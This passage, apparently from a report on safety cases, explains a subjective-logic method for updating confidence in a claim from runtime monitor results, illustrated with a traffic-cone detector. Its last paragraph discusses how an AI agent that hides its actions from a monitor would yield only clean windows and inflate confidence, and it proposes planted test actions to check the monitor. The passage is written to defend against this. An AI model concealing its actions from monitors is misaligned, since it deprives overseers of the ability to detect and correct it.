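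#### Updating confidence

Herd and Heinemann propose a way to update the calculated confidence in a claim using indicators. Their method uses subjective logic, which divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty. They try it on a simulated car function that detects traffic cones around roadworks. Before release, the detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. The usual formulas give 95.6% belief that it performs well enough, 4.3% disbelief and 0.1% uncertainty. Herd and Heinemann then add uncertainty to allow for doubts about the quality of the test data.

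During operation, a monitor checks each video frame and records a violation if the detector misses too large a share of the nearby cones. It groups the frames into separate time windows and computes an opinion for each one. Windows without violations gradually raise confidence in the original claim. If a violation occurs, the method immediately moves some belief to disbelief.

Ordinary counting would respond much more slowly. After 998 good observations and no bad ones, the formulas give 99.8% belief. One bad observation would lower this only to 99.7%, even if it was the first sign that the system's surroundings had changed. Herd and Heinemann depart from Bayes' rule to get a faster response. This is reasonable for an alarm, but the number is no longer the probability that an ordinary Bayesian calculation would give, so a company shouldn't compare it with a limit on risk as though it were.

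The method also assumes that the windows are independent, which may not be true if one attacker affects the agent for weeks. A more serious problem arises if the monitor can miss violations. An agent that had found a way to hide its actions, like the one METR and Redwood discovered, would produce only clean windows, and the calculated confidence would keep rising. The company could reduce this danger by repeating its check in every window with planted actions hidden in different ways, and counting a window as clean only if the monitor caught them.
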